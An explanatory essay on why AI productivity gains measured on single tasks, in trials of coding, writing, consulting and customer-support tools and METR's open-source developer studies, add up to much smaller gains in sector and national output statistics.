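# Why task-level AI uplift studies fail to add up to sector-wide gains

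## From time saved on one task to output in a sector

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text and computer code on request, make many tasks faster. Early trials in coding, writing and customer support found gains of about 15% to more than 50%, but the output of whole firms, industries and countries has risen far less. The economist Syverson (2026) estimates that US output per working hour has grown less than one percentage point a year faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s, and that the pick-up began when investment in AI was still small. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas cites the arrival of computers as a precedent, recalling the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity figures.

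A good part of the gap between task-level gains and sector output exists because the studies and the statistics measure different things, and a large gain on one task becomes a small one when converted into sector output. Economists disagree about what else explains the gap. Some expect the gain to arrive late, some think slower steps in the work offset it, and some doubt the studies or the statistics.

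### What the studies and the statistics measure

A task is a separable piece of work, such as writing one document or fixing one bug. Task-level studies measure uplift, the factor or percentage by which AI raises speed or output on a task. The most reliable design is the randomised trial, which assigns AI use by chance. Researchers may randomise people, giving half of a group of programmers an AI assistant and setting everyone the same job, or randomise tasks, letting one programmer use AI on some bugs but not others. They then compare the time taken, the number of items finished or the quality of the result. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a new tool tend to differ from those who do not, and they use it for the jobs it suits.

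The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook defines labour productivity as real output, the quantity of goods and services produced, divided by hours worked. For most industries, output means what the industry delivers to buyers outside it, so a memo that one colleague writes for another adds nothing unless it helps to produce something that an outsider buys. Hours include coffee breaks and machine downtime, so an employee who finishes a task early but stays at work does not reduce the hours counted.

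Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with the combined inputs of labour, capital and, at industry level, purchased energy, materials and services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator that costs as much as eight employees. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their TFP is equal because they dig the same length of trench for the same total spending. Carlos, with two workers and the same excavator, digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is higher than either's. Similarly, a firm that spends heavily on AI software and computing to save labour may raise its output per hour without raising its TFP.

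### One worker's week

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them (30%) writing code, and AI doubles the speed of writing it. Coding then takes 6 hours instead of 12, so the same week's work takes 34 hours. If the programmer uses the 6 spare hours to do more of everything in the old proportions, output rises by about 18% (40/34 ≈ 1.18).

The programmer might produce more by spending more of the week on code, now that coding takes less time. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), which describes how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. When σ is near zero, the job needs both kinds in fixed proportion, as when each new feature needs its own testing and is worth nothing without it. When σ is above 1, either kind can readily replace the other.

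Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and their effects, has worked out the general case. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, starts from a standard expression for total output. Call the time share of the task before AI s, the speed-up on it g, and the amounts of the task and of all other work, each relative to its old level, q₁ and q₂. Output relative to its old level is then

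[s·q₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)·q₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A worker who wants the most output divides the week so that one more hour would add equally much on either side. That condition multiplies the ratio of time on the task to time on everything else by g^(σ−1): the worker moves time towards the faster task if σ is above 1 and away from it if σ is below 1. Putting the new division of time back into the expression gives the worker's overall uplift, U:

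U = [s·g^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the exponent divides by zero, but the formula settles on a limit there, g^s. For the programmer, with s = 0.3, it gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Twice as fast (g = 2) | Five times as fast (g = 5) | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.62 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.20 | no limit |

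If coding speed doubles, the worker's output rises by 18% to 30%, depending on σ. The value of σ matters much more for larger speed-ups. With σ at 0, a machine that writes all the code instantly still leaves the other 28 hours of work, so output rises by a factor of only 40/28, or 1.43. With σ at 2, a fivefold speed-up more than doubles output.

The economists Jones and Tonetti, who model automation in the US economy since 1950, set σ at 0.3. They rely on estimates of how easily machines replace labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7 and are an upper bound on σ in their model. They also note that the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though the price of computing power collapsed and firms use vastly more of it. This is what one would expect if more computing cannot replace the other things production needs. *Growth effects of AI modest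 for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a simpler comparison from Jones, that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

Cunningham, by contrast, suspects that language models mostly help people with tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as literature reviews and fact checks, and that these tasks substitute for other work. The two views can both be right, since one concerns tasks across the whole economy over decades and the other concerns what a single person chooses to do on a given day. Data on 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub have since made possible a separate estimate for software.

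The time share in the formula has to be the share from before workers used AI. Suppose someone instead enters a share measured afterwards, when coding takes 30% of the week. If σ is 2, the formula gives a gain of 30% when the true gain is 18%, because the worker has already moved time towards the task that AI speeds up. If σ is 0, the formula understates the gain by the same amount. Cunningham gives the example of someone who spends five minutes a day on AI literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. This looks like a doubled working day, but nobody was spending eight hours a day on these reviews before, presumably because they were not worth it.

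### From the worker to the sector

The step from worker to sector relies on Hulten's theorem (Charles Hulten, 1978). Under the theorem, a small efficiency gain in one activity raises total output by the gain times the activity's share of cost. σ drops out because shifting time or money in response to a small change adds almost nothing. For large changes the theorem is only an approximation. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that using it for large changes amounts to assuming σ = 1, meaning that people do 1% more of a task when it takes 1% less time. That is why the programmer's 1.23 is often called the Hulten figure.

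If programmers' pay makes up a tenth of a sector's cost and two-fifths of them use AI in the way described, the sector's gain is 0.18 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 0.7%. Using 1.23 or 1.30 for the worker instead of 1.18 would raise this to 0.9% or 1.2%. Even the infinitely fast machine would bring only 1.7% at σ = 0. Syverson computes a sector's contribution to national productivity growth as its own growth times its share of all hours worked. If the sector employs 5% of the country's hours, its 0.7% gain therefore makes a one-time contribution of less than 0.04 percentage points.

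Arithmetic therefore explains much of the gap between "twice as fast" and a barely visible change in the statistics. The gap appears in this example even though no one wasted time and AI didn't fail at anything. The useful comparison is between a sector's measured gain and the 0.7% that is arithmetically possible, and it is an open question how much of a shortfall remains after that comparison.

To find how much a productivity gain among some workers raises total output, the gain must be multiplied by those workers' share of value added, a step that is easy to skip. Haskel (2025), in *AI and productivity*, describes a calculation by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek: if generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work accounts for 60% of all value added, total output rises by 18%. Haskel explains why this multiplication is valid.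 Hulten's weight for an industry is its gross output divided by the economy's total value added. These weights sum to more than one because a more efficient industry also supplies cheaper inputs to others. If AI raises only the productivity of labour, the weight is multiplied by labour's share of the industry's gross output. Gross output then cancels, leaving the industry's wage bill as a share of total value added.

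This is sound, but the 30% has to be the average gain across all cognitive workers and all their tasks. A 30% gain on one task in a trial implies a much smaller average. If the task takes 30% of the week and σ is 1, the worker gains 8%. If two-fifths of cognitive workers use the tool, the economy gains about 2%.

### What each step takes for granted

The 0.7% is itself a favourable figure, since every step towards it rests on something that may not hold.

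First, it treats the tasks in the study as typical of the 12 hours. Imas notes that trials tend to pick narrow, well-defined tasks. If AI doubles the speed of writing new functions but doesn't speed up untangling old ones, the formula should use a g well below 2.

The 18% figure also assumes that the AI's output is ready to use. Suppose the programmer spends 2 of the 6 hours saved checking and correcting the code. The old week's work then takes 36 hours, and the gain falls from 18% to 11%. Someone else may also have to correct some of the errors later. *Queue & AI* (2026) models work in which AI shortens the first draft, but some errors get past human review and come back as repairs. The usual method, multiplying the share of exposed tasks by the average saving, then overstates the organisation's gain because part of the work has only moved. In that model, the average task can get faster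 while waiting times across the whole workflow rise sharply.

The formula also holds productivity in the other 28 hours constant. *The import of cross-task productivity* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) argues that people get better at one task by doing a related one. For example, programmers debug their own code more easily than code they did not write. If using AI for the coding made the remaining work take 10% longer, the programmer's gain would drop from 18% to about 9%, but a trial that timed only the coding would still show coding speed doubling.

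Perhaps the weakest assumption is that the worker uses the freed time well. If the programmer writes the same amount of code in 6 hours and spends the rest of the time waiting for a colleague's approval, neither output nor recorded hours change. In their calculation for AI, Jones and Tonetti suppose that a group of tasks becomes infinitely productive while the effort on all other tasks stays the same. With σ at 0.3 and a group that makes up 30% of cost, their formula gives a gain of about 17%. If the freed time moves to the remaining tasks, the formula for U gives 66%.

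Even people who reallocate their time may do it badly. METR (2026) points out that people act on the speed-up they believe they get, which can differ from the real one, that they may use a tool now to learn it for later, and that it is hard to give anyone the right incentive to maximise their output.

Applying the trial's result to a sector also assumes that the two-fifths who use AI resemble the people in the trial. Trial participants often get instruction and a tool suited to the job. Outside trials, workers choose whether and how to use AI, and in a survey by the consulting firm BCG that Imas cites, only 36% felt they had been properly trained.

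Finally, customers have to want the extra output. Syverson describes the usual mechanism as lower costs leading to lower prices, which lead customers to buy more. If they don't buy more, the sector can still raise its output per hour by employing fewer hours. But if a firm keeps its staff and produces reports that nobody outside the firm pays for, those reports don't add to the output that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts.

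The statistics can also miss a real gain. When a firm pays employees to redesign its work around AI, it is investing, much as if they had put up a new office building. Accountants would record the building as output, but they record the redesign only as a cost, so measured productivity falls below the true figure while firms are reorganising. Syverson, with Brynjolfsson and the economist Daniel Rock, estimated that for earlier technologies this understatement could last well over a decade. Later the error reverses, because the new way of working helps to produce output but is not counted as an input, and measured productivity growth is then too high.

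## The early trials in coding, writing and customer support

The arithmetic so far takes the speed-up on a task as given. Many of the generative AI speed-ups that economists use, including those behind two growth forecasts discussed later, come from five studies of programmers, office professionals, consultants and support agents. The studies appeared between 2023 and 2026, but the tools in them date from 2020 to 2023. The gains were largest on tasks devised for an experiment and much smaller when researchers followed people in their ordinary jobs.

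### Work devised for an experiment

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool that suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork, mostly from India and Pakistan, and gave a randomly chosen 45 access to Copilot. Everyone had to write the same toy web server, a program that reads a request as text and returns the right reply. The program counted as finished when it passed twelve automatic tests, which the participants could see, and those who finished faster were paid more, up to $160.

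Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the control group's 161. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. Participants guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, which understated the effect. Nobody had to use or maintain the code afterwards, and the researchers did not study its quality. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

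Noy and Zhang studied writing in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2023). They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers, and gave each of them two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. The group with access finished it in 17 minutes on average, against 27 for the control group. Graders from the same occupations, who did not know which group had written each text, scored this group's work 18% higher.

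Only those graders read the work. Noy and Zhang left out tasks that needed precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, partly because checking the facts in open-ended research would have exceeded their budget for graders. A real employer would have to pay for that checking. The participants did little checking themselves. A third of those with access said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who edited it spent about three minutes on average, and their edits did not improve their grades. In surveys after the trial, about a third of the people who did not use ChatGPT at work said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it had no information about their customers or products.

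*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 with 758 BCG consultants. The "jagged frontier" is the paper's name for the uneven limit of what AI can do, where two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides. Senior BCG staff and the researchers designed the tasks together and tested them beforehand to confirm which side each was on.

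About half the consultants worked through 18 short tasks on launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had confirmed that GPT-4 handled such tasks well from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers 30% to 34% higher.

The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that changed what the figures meant. The designers had built the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the material. The share of consultants who gave the right answer was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. The AI users were 18% to 30% quicker, but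 dividing each group's average time by its success rate gives about 44 minutes of work per correct recommendation in all three groups. On this task, GPT-4 therefore didn't reduce the time needed per correct recommendation, even before counting the harm from acting on bad advice.

Mistakes could be hard to catch, because AI made the wrong answers more convincing. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent than the control group's, even when the recommendations were wrong. In the trial, no manager or client had to find the mistakes. The results also do not give an average effect on a consultant's work, because the designers decided how many tasks lay on each side of the frontier.

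### Ordinary jobs

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who used chat to answer small American firms' questions about business software. An assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. Customers in effect chose the tasks by asking for help. The study measured the number of problems an agent solved per hour, which rose by 15%.

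The company introduced the assistant in stages, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Managers chose which agents got it next as training places became free, so this was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared how each agent's results changed after getting the assistant with how other agents' results changed over the same months. The chosen agents were already more productive, solving 2.0 problems an hour before they had the assistant, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The estimated gain is 24% if differences between individual agents are ignored, and 15% after allowing for those differences and for experience.

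The method still assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which would be false if managers picked people who were about to improve. To guard against this, the paper also estimates the gain using the date when the assistant first reached an agent's team, which did not depend on that agent. This estimate was larger. The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents. Records of its control group were not available, so the paper compares the treated agents with everyone else, and the result was similar. An earlier version, from 2023, put the average gain at 14%, a figure that other writers still quote.

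The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady through the end of the data. On average, customers were about as satisfied as before and had their problems solved about as often. They also asked for a manager less often, which saves time not counted in problems solved per hour.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials of Copilot, covering 4,867 developers in total. Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials between September 2022 and December 2023, for two to eight months each. The companies offered Copilot to a random group first, and everyone carried on with their normal work. The researchers counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits to be added to a shared program, usually after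 a colleague has reviewed them.

Developers who took up Copilot because of the offer completed 26% more pull requests a week. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, and the results differed between the companies. Accenture abandoned a further trial after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. Including its very noisy data lowers the average increase to 21%.

The 26% gain is for developers who used the tool, not for everyone who was offered it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who got the offer signed up in the first two weeks, and 44% had done so after 29 weeks. Cui and colleagues compared all the developers at Microsoft and Accenture who got an offer with all those who did not, and found a gain of 4.7%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. This lower figure is the better guide to what a firm gains from buying the tool, at least in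 the first months. Cui and colleagues expect it to understate later gains because far more developers now use such tools.

The count of pull requests leaves out the time colleagues spent reviewing the code. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality did not fall there. But at Accenture, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

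### Why the gains shrink in ordinary work

The review *Vibe Coding* notes that every later study of a broader group of programmers found a smaller effect than the 55.8% of the first Copilot trial, and that the three company trials roughly halved it. *Vibe Coding* (2026) compares two different units here, and in the same unit the fall is much larger. The 55.8% is a cut in the time a task takes, whereas the 26% is extra output per week. Someone who needs 55.8% less time works 2.26 times as fast and can produce 126% more in the same time. Converting all five results this way gives the following:

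| Work | Who chose it | How long | Who checked or used the result | Extra output in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy web server | Researchers | One task | Automatic tests | 126% |
| Office writing | Researchers | One task | Paid graders | 59% |
| Shoe launch | BCG and researchers | One session | Paid graders | 34% |
| Software at three companies | Developers and their employers | 2 to 8 months | Colleagues | 26% for users, 5% for all with an offer |
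| Customer support | Customers | Several months | Customers | 15% |

The figures in the last column are not strictly comparable, because the tools and occupations differ and the column omits some gains in quality. Even so, the gains get smaller as the work studied goes from a single assigned task to a normal working week.

Part of the fall comes from the dilution described earlier, which Cui and colleagues also point to, since developers do much besides coding. If coding took 30% of the week, as in the programmer example, working 2.26 times as fast on it would raise total output by 20% to 28% for σ between 0 and 1. The measured 26% lies in that range, but the 30% is only an illustration and the estimate is imprecise, so this does not prove that dilution explains the whole difference.

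The experiments also tend to use tasks that AI does well, even when the researchers aren't trying to make it look good. An experimenter needs a task that many strangers can do from the same instructions in about an hour, and that someone can mark. Such a task suits a language model because the instructions contain all the information the task requires. Noy and Zhang expect smaller direct gains in the real economy than in their trial because many real jobs have vague aims and require workers to decide for themselves what needs doing.

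*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial among a company's own developers, found that those with AI were about 21% faster, which was also a smaller effect than in the toy web server trial. In trials in 2025 and 2026, METR timed developers on real work in projects they already knew well.

Field studies also have selection effects. The support company bought an assistant for work that consists of similar conversations, and it had already recorded many of them, which it could use to train the system. The same technology may bring less than a 15% gain in a job that leaves no such record.

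### Who gains most

Gains also varied widely between workers. In the support study, the least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. New agents who had used the assistant for two months did as well as agents who had worked without it for more than six months.

The assistant's training helps to explain this. The company trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents, so it passed their methods on to everyone else. The best agents had little to learn from it, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that its suggestions may have distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

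In the company trials of Copilot, developers with less time at Microsoft than the median completed 39% more pull requests, and those with more time completed 13% more, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. In the writing experiment, people whose first text had scored badly wrote much better ones with ChatGPT, while good writers kept their high marks. Both groups saved about ten minutes. Among the BCG consultants, both the stronger and weaker halves gained, but the weaker half gained more.

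There are exceptions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a trial with small-business owners in Kenya in which AI advice helped the stronger performers and left the weaker ones worse off. The freelancers who programmed for more hours a day also gained more from Copilot, and *How much does AI impact development speed?* found weaker evidence of the same pattern.

These differences matter for a sector's output when experienced workers produce most of what it sells. Suppose half of a firm's staff are novices, who become 30% more productive with AI, and half are experts, who gain nothing. The average gain per worker is 15%. But if the experts produce 70% of the firm's output by value, the novices' gain applies only to the remaining 30%, and total output rises by 9%.

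How much the published figures need this correction depends on the work. Both field studies divide the extra output by the average output, so a worker who completes more already counts for more. But they don't account for some chats or pull requests being worth more than others. At the support company, chats went to whichever agent was free, so experienced agents did not get more valuable problems and the correction is probably small. In software it could be large, because a senior developer's decision about how a system should work can be worth many small fixes. None of the five studies measured the value of the output in money.

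Problems solved per hour can also understate the value of gains among novices, because it leaves out savings on hiring and training. New agents with the assistant were less likely to leave. By industry estimates, 60% of support agents leave each year, and replacing one in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000.

### Newer evidence and support work as a whole

All five studies tested tools that are now old. Copilot in 2022 and 2023 completed lines and short passages of code, and none of the participants had a system that could carry out a whole programming project alone. Some of the findings may no longer hold. A later model might solve the case that GPT-4 failed to solve, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect the frontier to move. A better model might also help experts more, or replace the novices whom earlier models helped. But experimenters would still choose short tasks that are easy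 to mark, and their studies would still leave out the time of anyone who checks the work later.

In the BCG trial, run slightly later than the ChatGPT writing trial, GPT-4 also improved consultants' press releases and memos. Newer evidence on customer support comes from *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a large randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Alibaba built the assistant in 2023, so it dates from the same period as the tools in the earlier trials. It diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions to agents who handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries, often in several chats at once.

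Agents with access to the assistant finished chats faster and received better ratings. But their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the assistant improved the conversation without solving more problems. The weaker agents again gained most. The top fifth of agents received lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back. When these agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly in the chat's later stages, and more customers wrote again within ten minutes.

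This makes the number of chats a poor measure of output. If a customer has to ask twice, the agent has completed two chats and solved one problem. A firm that counted only chats per hour would record the top agents' extra chats as a gain.

Neither study shows what happened to support work as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, the firm's total demand for support staff or whom it hired. The number of problems depends on customers, so agents who solve 15% more per hour need about 13% fewer hours to solve the same number. For the gain to reach the statistics, the firm would have to cut those hours. With 60% of agents leaving each year, it could do so within about three months by not replacing those who leave. If it keeps everyone, customers wait less and agents have more time between chats, which may benefit both considerably, but measured productivity stays the same.

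## METR's trials with open-source developers, 2025 and 2026

The coding trials described so far either set programmers an artificial exercise or counted pull requests, a number developers can raise by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR's 2025 trial avoided both problems, and the experienced programmers in it took longer with AI than without it. A second trial, begun that August, suggested a speed-up, but so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR considers the figures unreliable.

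### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and 1.1 million lines long. Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, called issues, such as bug fixes and new features. METR asked the developers to break up any issue that would take more than two hours, and to forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue.

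Because the developers had listed their issues before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by dividing the work differently afterwards. When METR allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with an interactive agent that can search and edit files, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported the time they spent on each issue, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The measure therefore includes the developer's checking and correcting, but not the reviewer's time.

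The developers completed 246 issues. Those on which they could use AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so the developers got about 16% less done per hour when AI was allowed.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, although they had actually taken longer with it. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result, and both groups expected an average saving of nearly 40%.

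The size of the slowdown depends on the averaging method. Random assignment happened to allow AI on slightly harder issues, so a plain comparison of average times gives a 34% slowdown. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts of difficulty and got 19%. Their method averages percentage changes, so short and long issues count equally. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, finds that the developers spent 24% more hours in total with AI. Times with AI were more spread out, and a few very long overruns weigh more in a total than in an average of percentages. The 24% is the better figure to compare with sector statistics, which also rest on total hours.

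The trial also had only sixteen developers. Using one method suited to small samples, *Counting the Bandages* gets an interval from 0.2% less time with AI to 42% more, which just includes no effect. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that results would vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a true slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not save these developers the 40% of their time that the experts predicted, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down at all.

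### Why the work took longer

METR allowed developers to use AI but did not require it. Developers who could tell that AI was slowing them down would have stopped using it, and the worst possible result would have been no change. An explanation of a slowdown therefore has to cover why developers kept using AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The first is that developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it too much.

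The other four factors concern the match between the tool and the work. The developers knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on issues where they rated themselves expert or said they could work from memory. By contrast, one developer who had never used a particular feature of the version-control system estimated that AI saved three hours on it. AI also performed badly on very large projects, sometimes editing unrelated parts of a file. It lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have, such as which odd-looking line must stay because old data depend on it.

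The AI's output was often not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line it wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the result away and did the work by hand.

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. The share of time with no activity on screen also rose somewhat.

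Becker and colleagues also checked the trial for flaws. Some developers had to learn a new editor, but those who used a similar editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. In 54 recordings, the researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use. They could not determine whether AI led developers to do more than the issue required. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, though this difference may be due to chance. If the extra code was useful, part of the slowdown came from doing more work. But developers who said AI had expanded their issues were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against this explanation.

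The result fits the support study, in which the most skilled agents gained nothing from their AI assistant. The setting was nearly the opposite of the toy web server task, where the code was new to everyone. Becker and colleagues do not present their 16 developers as typical of software work, and they think AI may well have greatly sped up small new projects in the same months.

### Why the developers misjudged their speed

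The developers were good at judging which issues would take long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6, both with and without AI. They misjudged only the difference AI made, which is much harder to observe because nobody does the same issue twice. A developer who finishes in 70 minutes with AI never finds out that the issue would have taken 60 without it. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that the trial's data are compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3% of issues or as many as 82%.

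Comparing a developer's own times with and without AI doesn't solve this either. The average participant completed about 15 issues, which differed greatly in length. METR's estimate for one developer ranged from a 40% speed-up to a 200% slowdown.

Some developers told METR that work with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work. If so, the worker benefits, but output per hour doesn't reflect it. Freelancers in the first Copilot trial instead underestimated their speed-up, so adjusting all self-reports down by a fixed amount would not make them accurate. This matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR gives reasons to doubt a gain of that size.

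### A participant's objections

One of the 16 developers objected publicly, mainly to the conclusions others were drawing. The developer argued that models had improved so much since February 2025 that it would be a mistake to still cite the slowdown a few months later. Some of the lost time also had simple fixes. In everyday work, the developer had tended to turn to social media while the AI was working and stay there long after it finished, which a sound alert could prevent. Stored instructions could stop the AI from repeatedly breaking the same style rules.

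The developer's most important point was that they had held back issues that seemed too important or too daunting to do by hand, because METR's coin flip might forbid AI. They had also left out large, open-ended new work because short, well-defined issues suited the study better, even though AI might have helped more with the excluded work. Other readers replied that the trial had just shown that developers are unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. The developer admitted to being less confident, but the objection about missing issues doesn't depend on anyone's memory of their speed.

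Critics also argued that developers paid by the hour had no reason to hurry. METR had considered bonuses for finished issues but rejected them because they would reward developers for splitting issues or lowering their standards. The hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so it would bias the comparison only if it slowed developers more in one condition than in the other.

METR saw a related risk that developers who rely heavily on AI might have stayed away because they would lose it on half their work. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it made them unlikely to join another such study.

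### The trial begun in August 2025

In its second trial METR kept the same basic design and enlarged the group to 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, the stores that hold a project's files and their history. Ten of the developers came from the first trial. The 47 new ones worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then many programmers had moved from editors like Cursor to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a longer piece of work on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported these results:

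| | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means tasks took less time. For the returning developers, the 18% saving amounts to 22% more output per hour. But both late-2025 intervals include zero, and the estimate for returning developers is unstable because there were so few of them. *Counting the Bandages* compares total hours and gets a 25% saving for the same group.

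The new developers worked on smaller and newer projects, yet they appear to have gained less from AI than the returning developers. If AI had slowed the first group because their projects were old, large and familiar, the new developers should have gained more. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. It may also come from differences in which people and tasks were missing from each group, and METR found that many were missing.

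### Why METR distrusts the second result

More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR thinks that the missing tasks are a minority of the total.

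The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Suppose a developer values an hour at $100 and has a task of the kind just described. If the coin flip forbids AI, the developer has to work 18 extra hours. Those hours leave the developer $900 better off at $150 an hour, but $900 worse off at $50. Lower pay therefore keeps the tasks on which AI saves the most time out of the study. Still, METR attributes most of the change to developers' higher expectations of AI.

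Agents also made time hard to measure, because a developer can set an agent to work on one task and turn to something else until it finishes. Suppose two tasks would take an hour each by hand, and a developer using two agents at once finishes both in an hour. Recording half an hour for each task gives the true saving of 50%, but recording an hour for each, because both were under way throughout, shows no saving. Forgetting to count the minutes spent supervising an agent would overstate the saving.

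Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is. Developers also reported that code they produced with AI sometimes differed in quality or in the amount of testing and documentation, so the results were not always comparable.

METR (2026) concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further, describing the newer data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. The measured times alone cannot establish that, so the conclusion also rests on what developers said about the tasks they left out. The first trial showed that developers' expectations about AI can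 be badly wrong, and AI may have helped less with some of the omitted tasks than they believed.

### How much the missing tasks can hide

The bias can be large. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, with AI saving 5% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four. AI would cut the total from 600 minutes to 402, a true saving of 33%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, because losing AI on the others would be too painful, the trial finds a saving of 5%. If the developer holds back just two of the four, the trial finds about 23%. Random assignment does not remove this bias because it applies only to submitted tasks.

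TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in METR's data. AI saved 6% of developers' time over the whole sample. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so the forecasts gave some information about where AI helps. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%.

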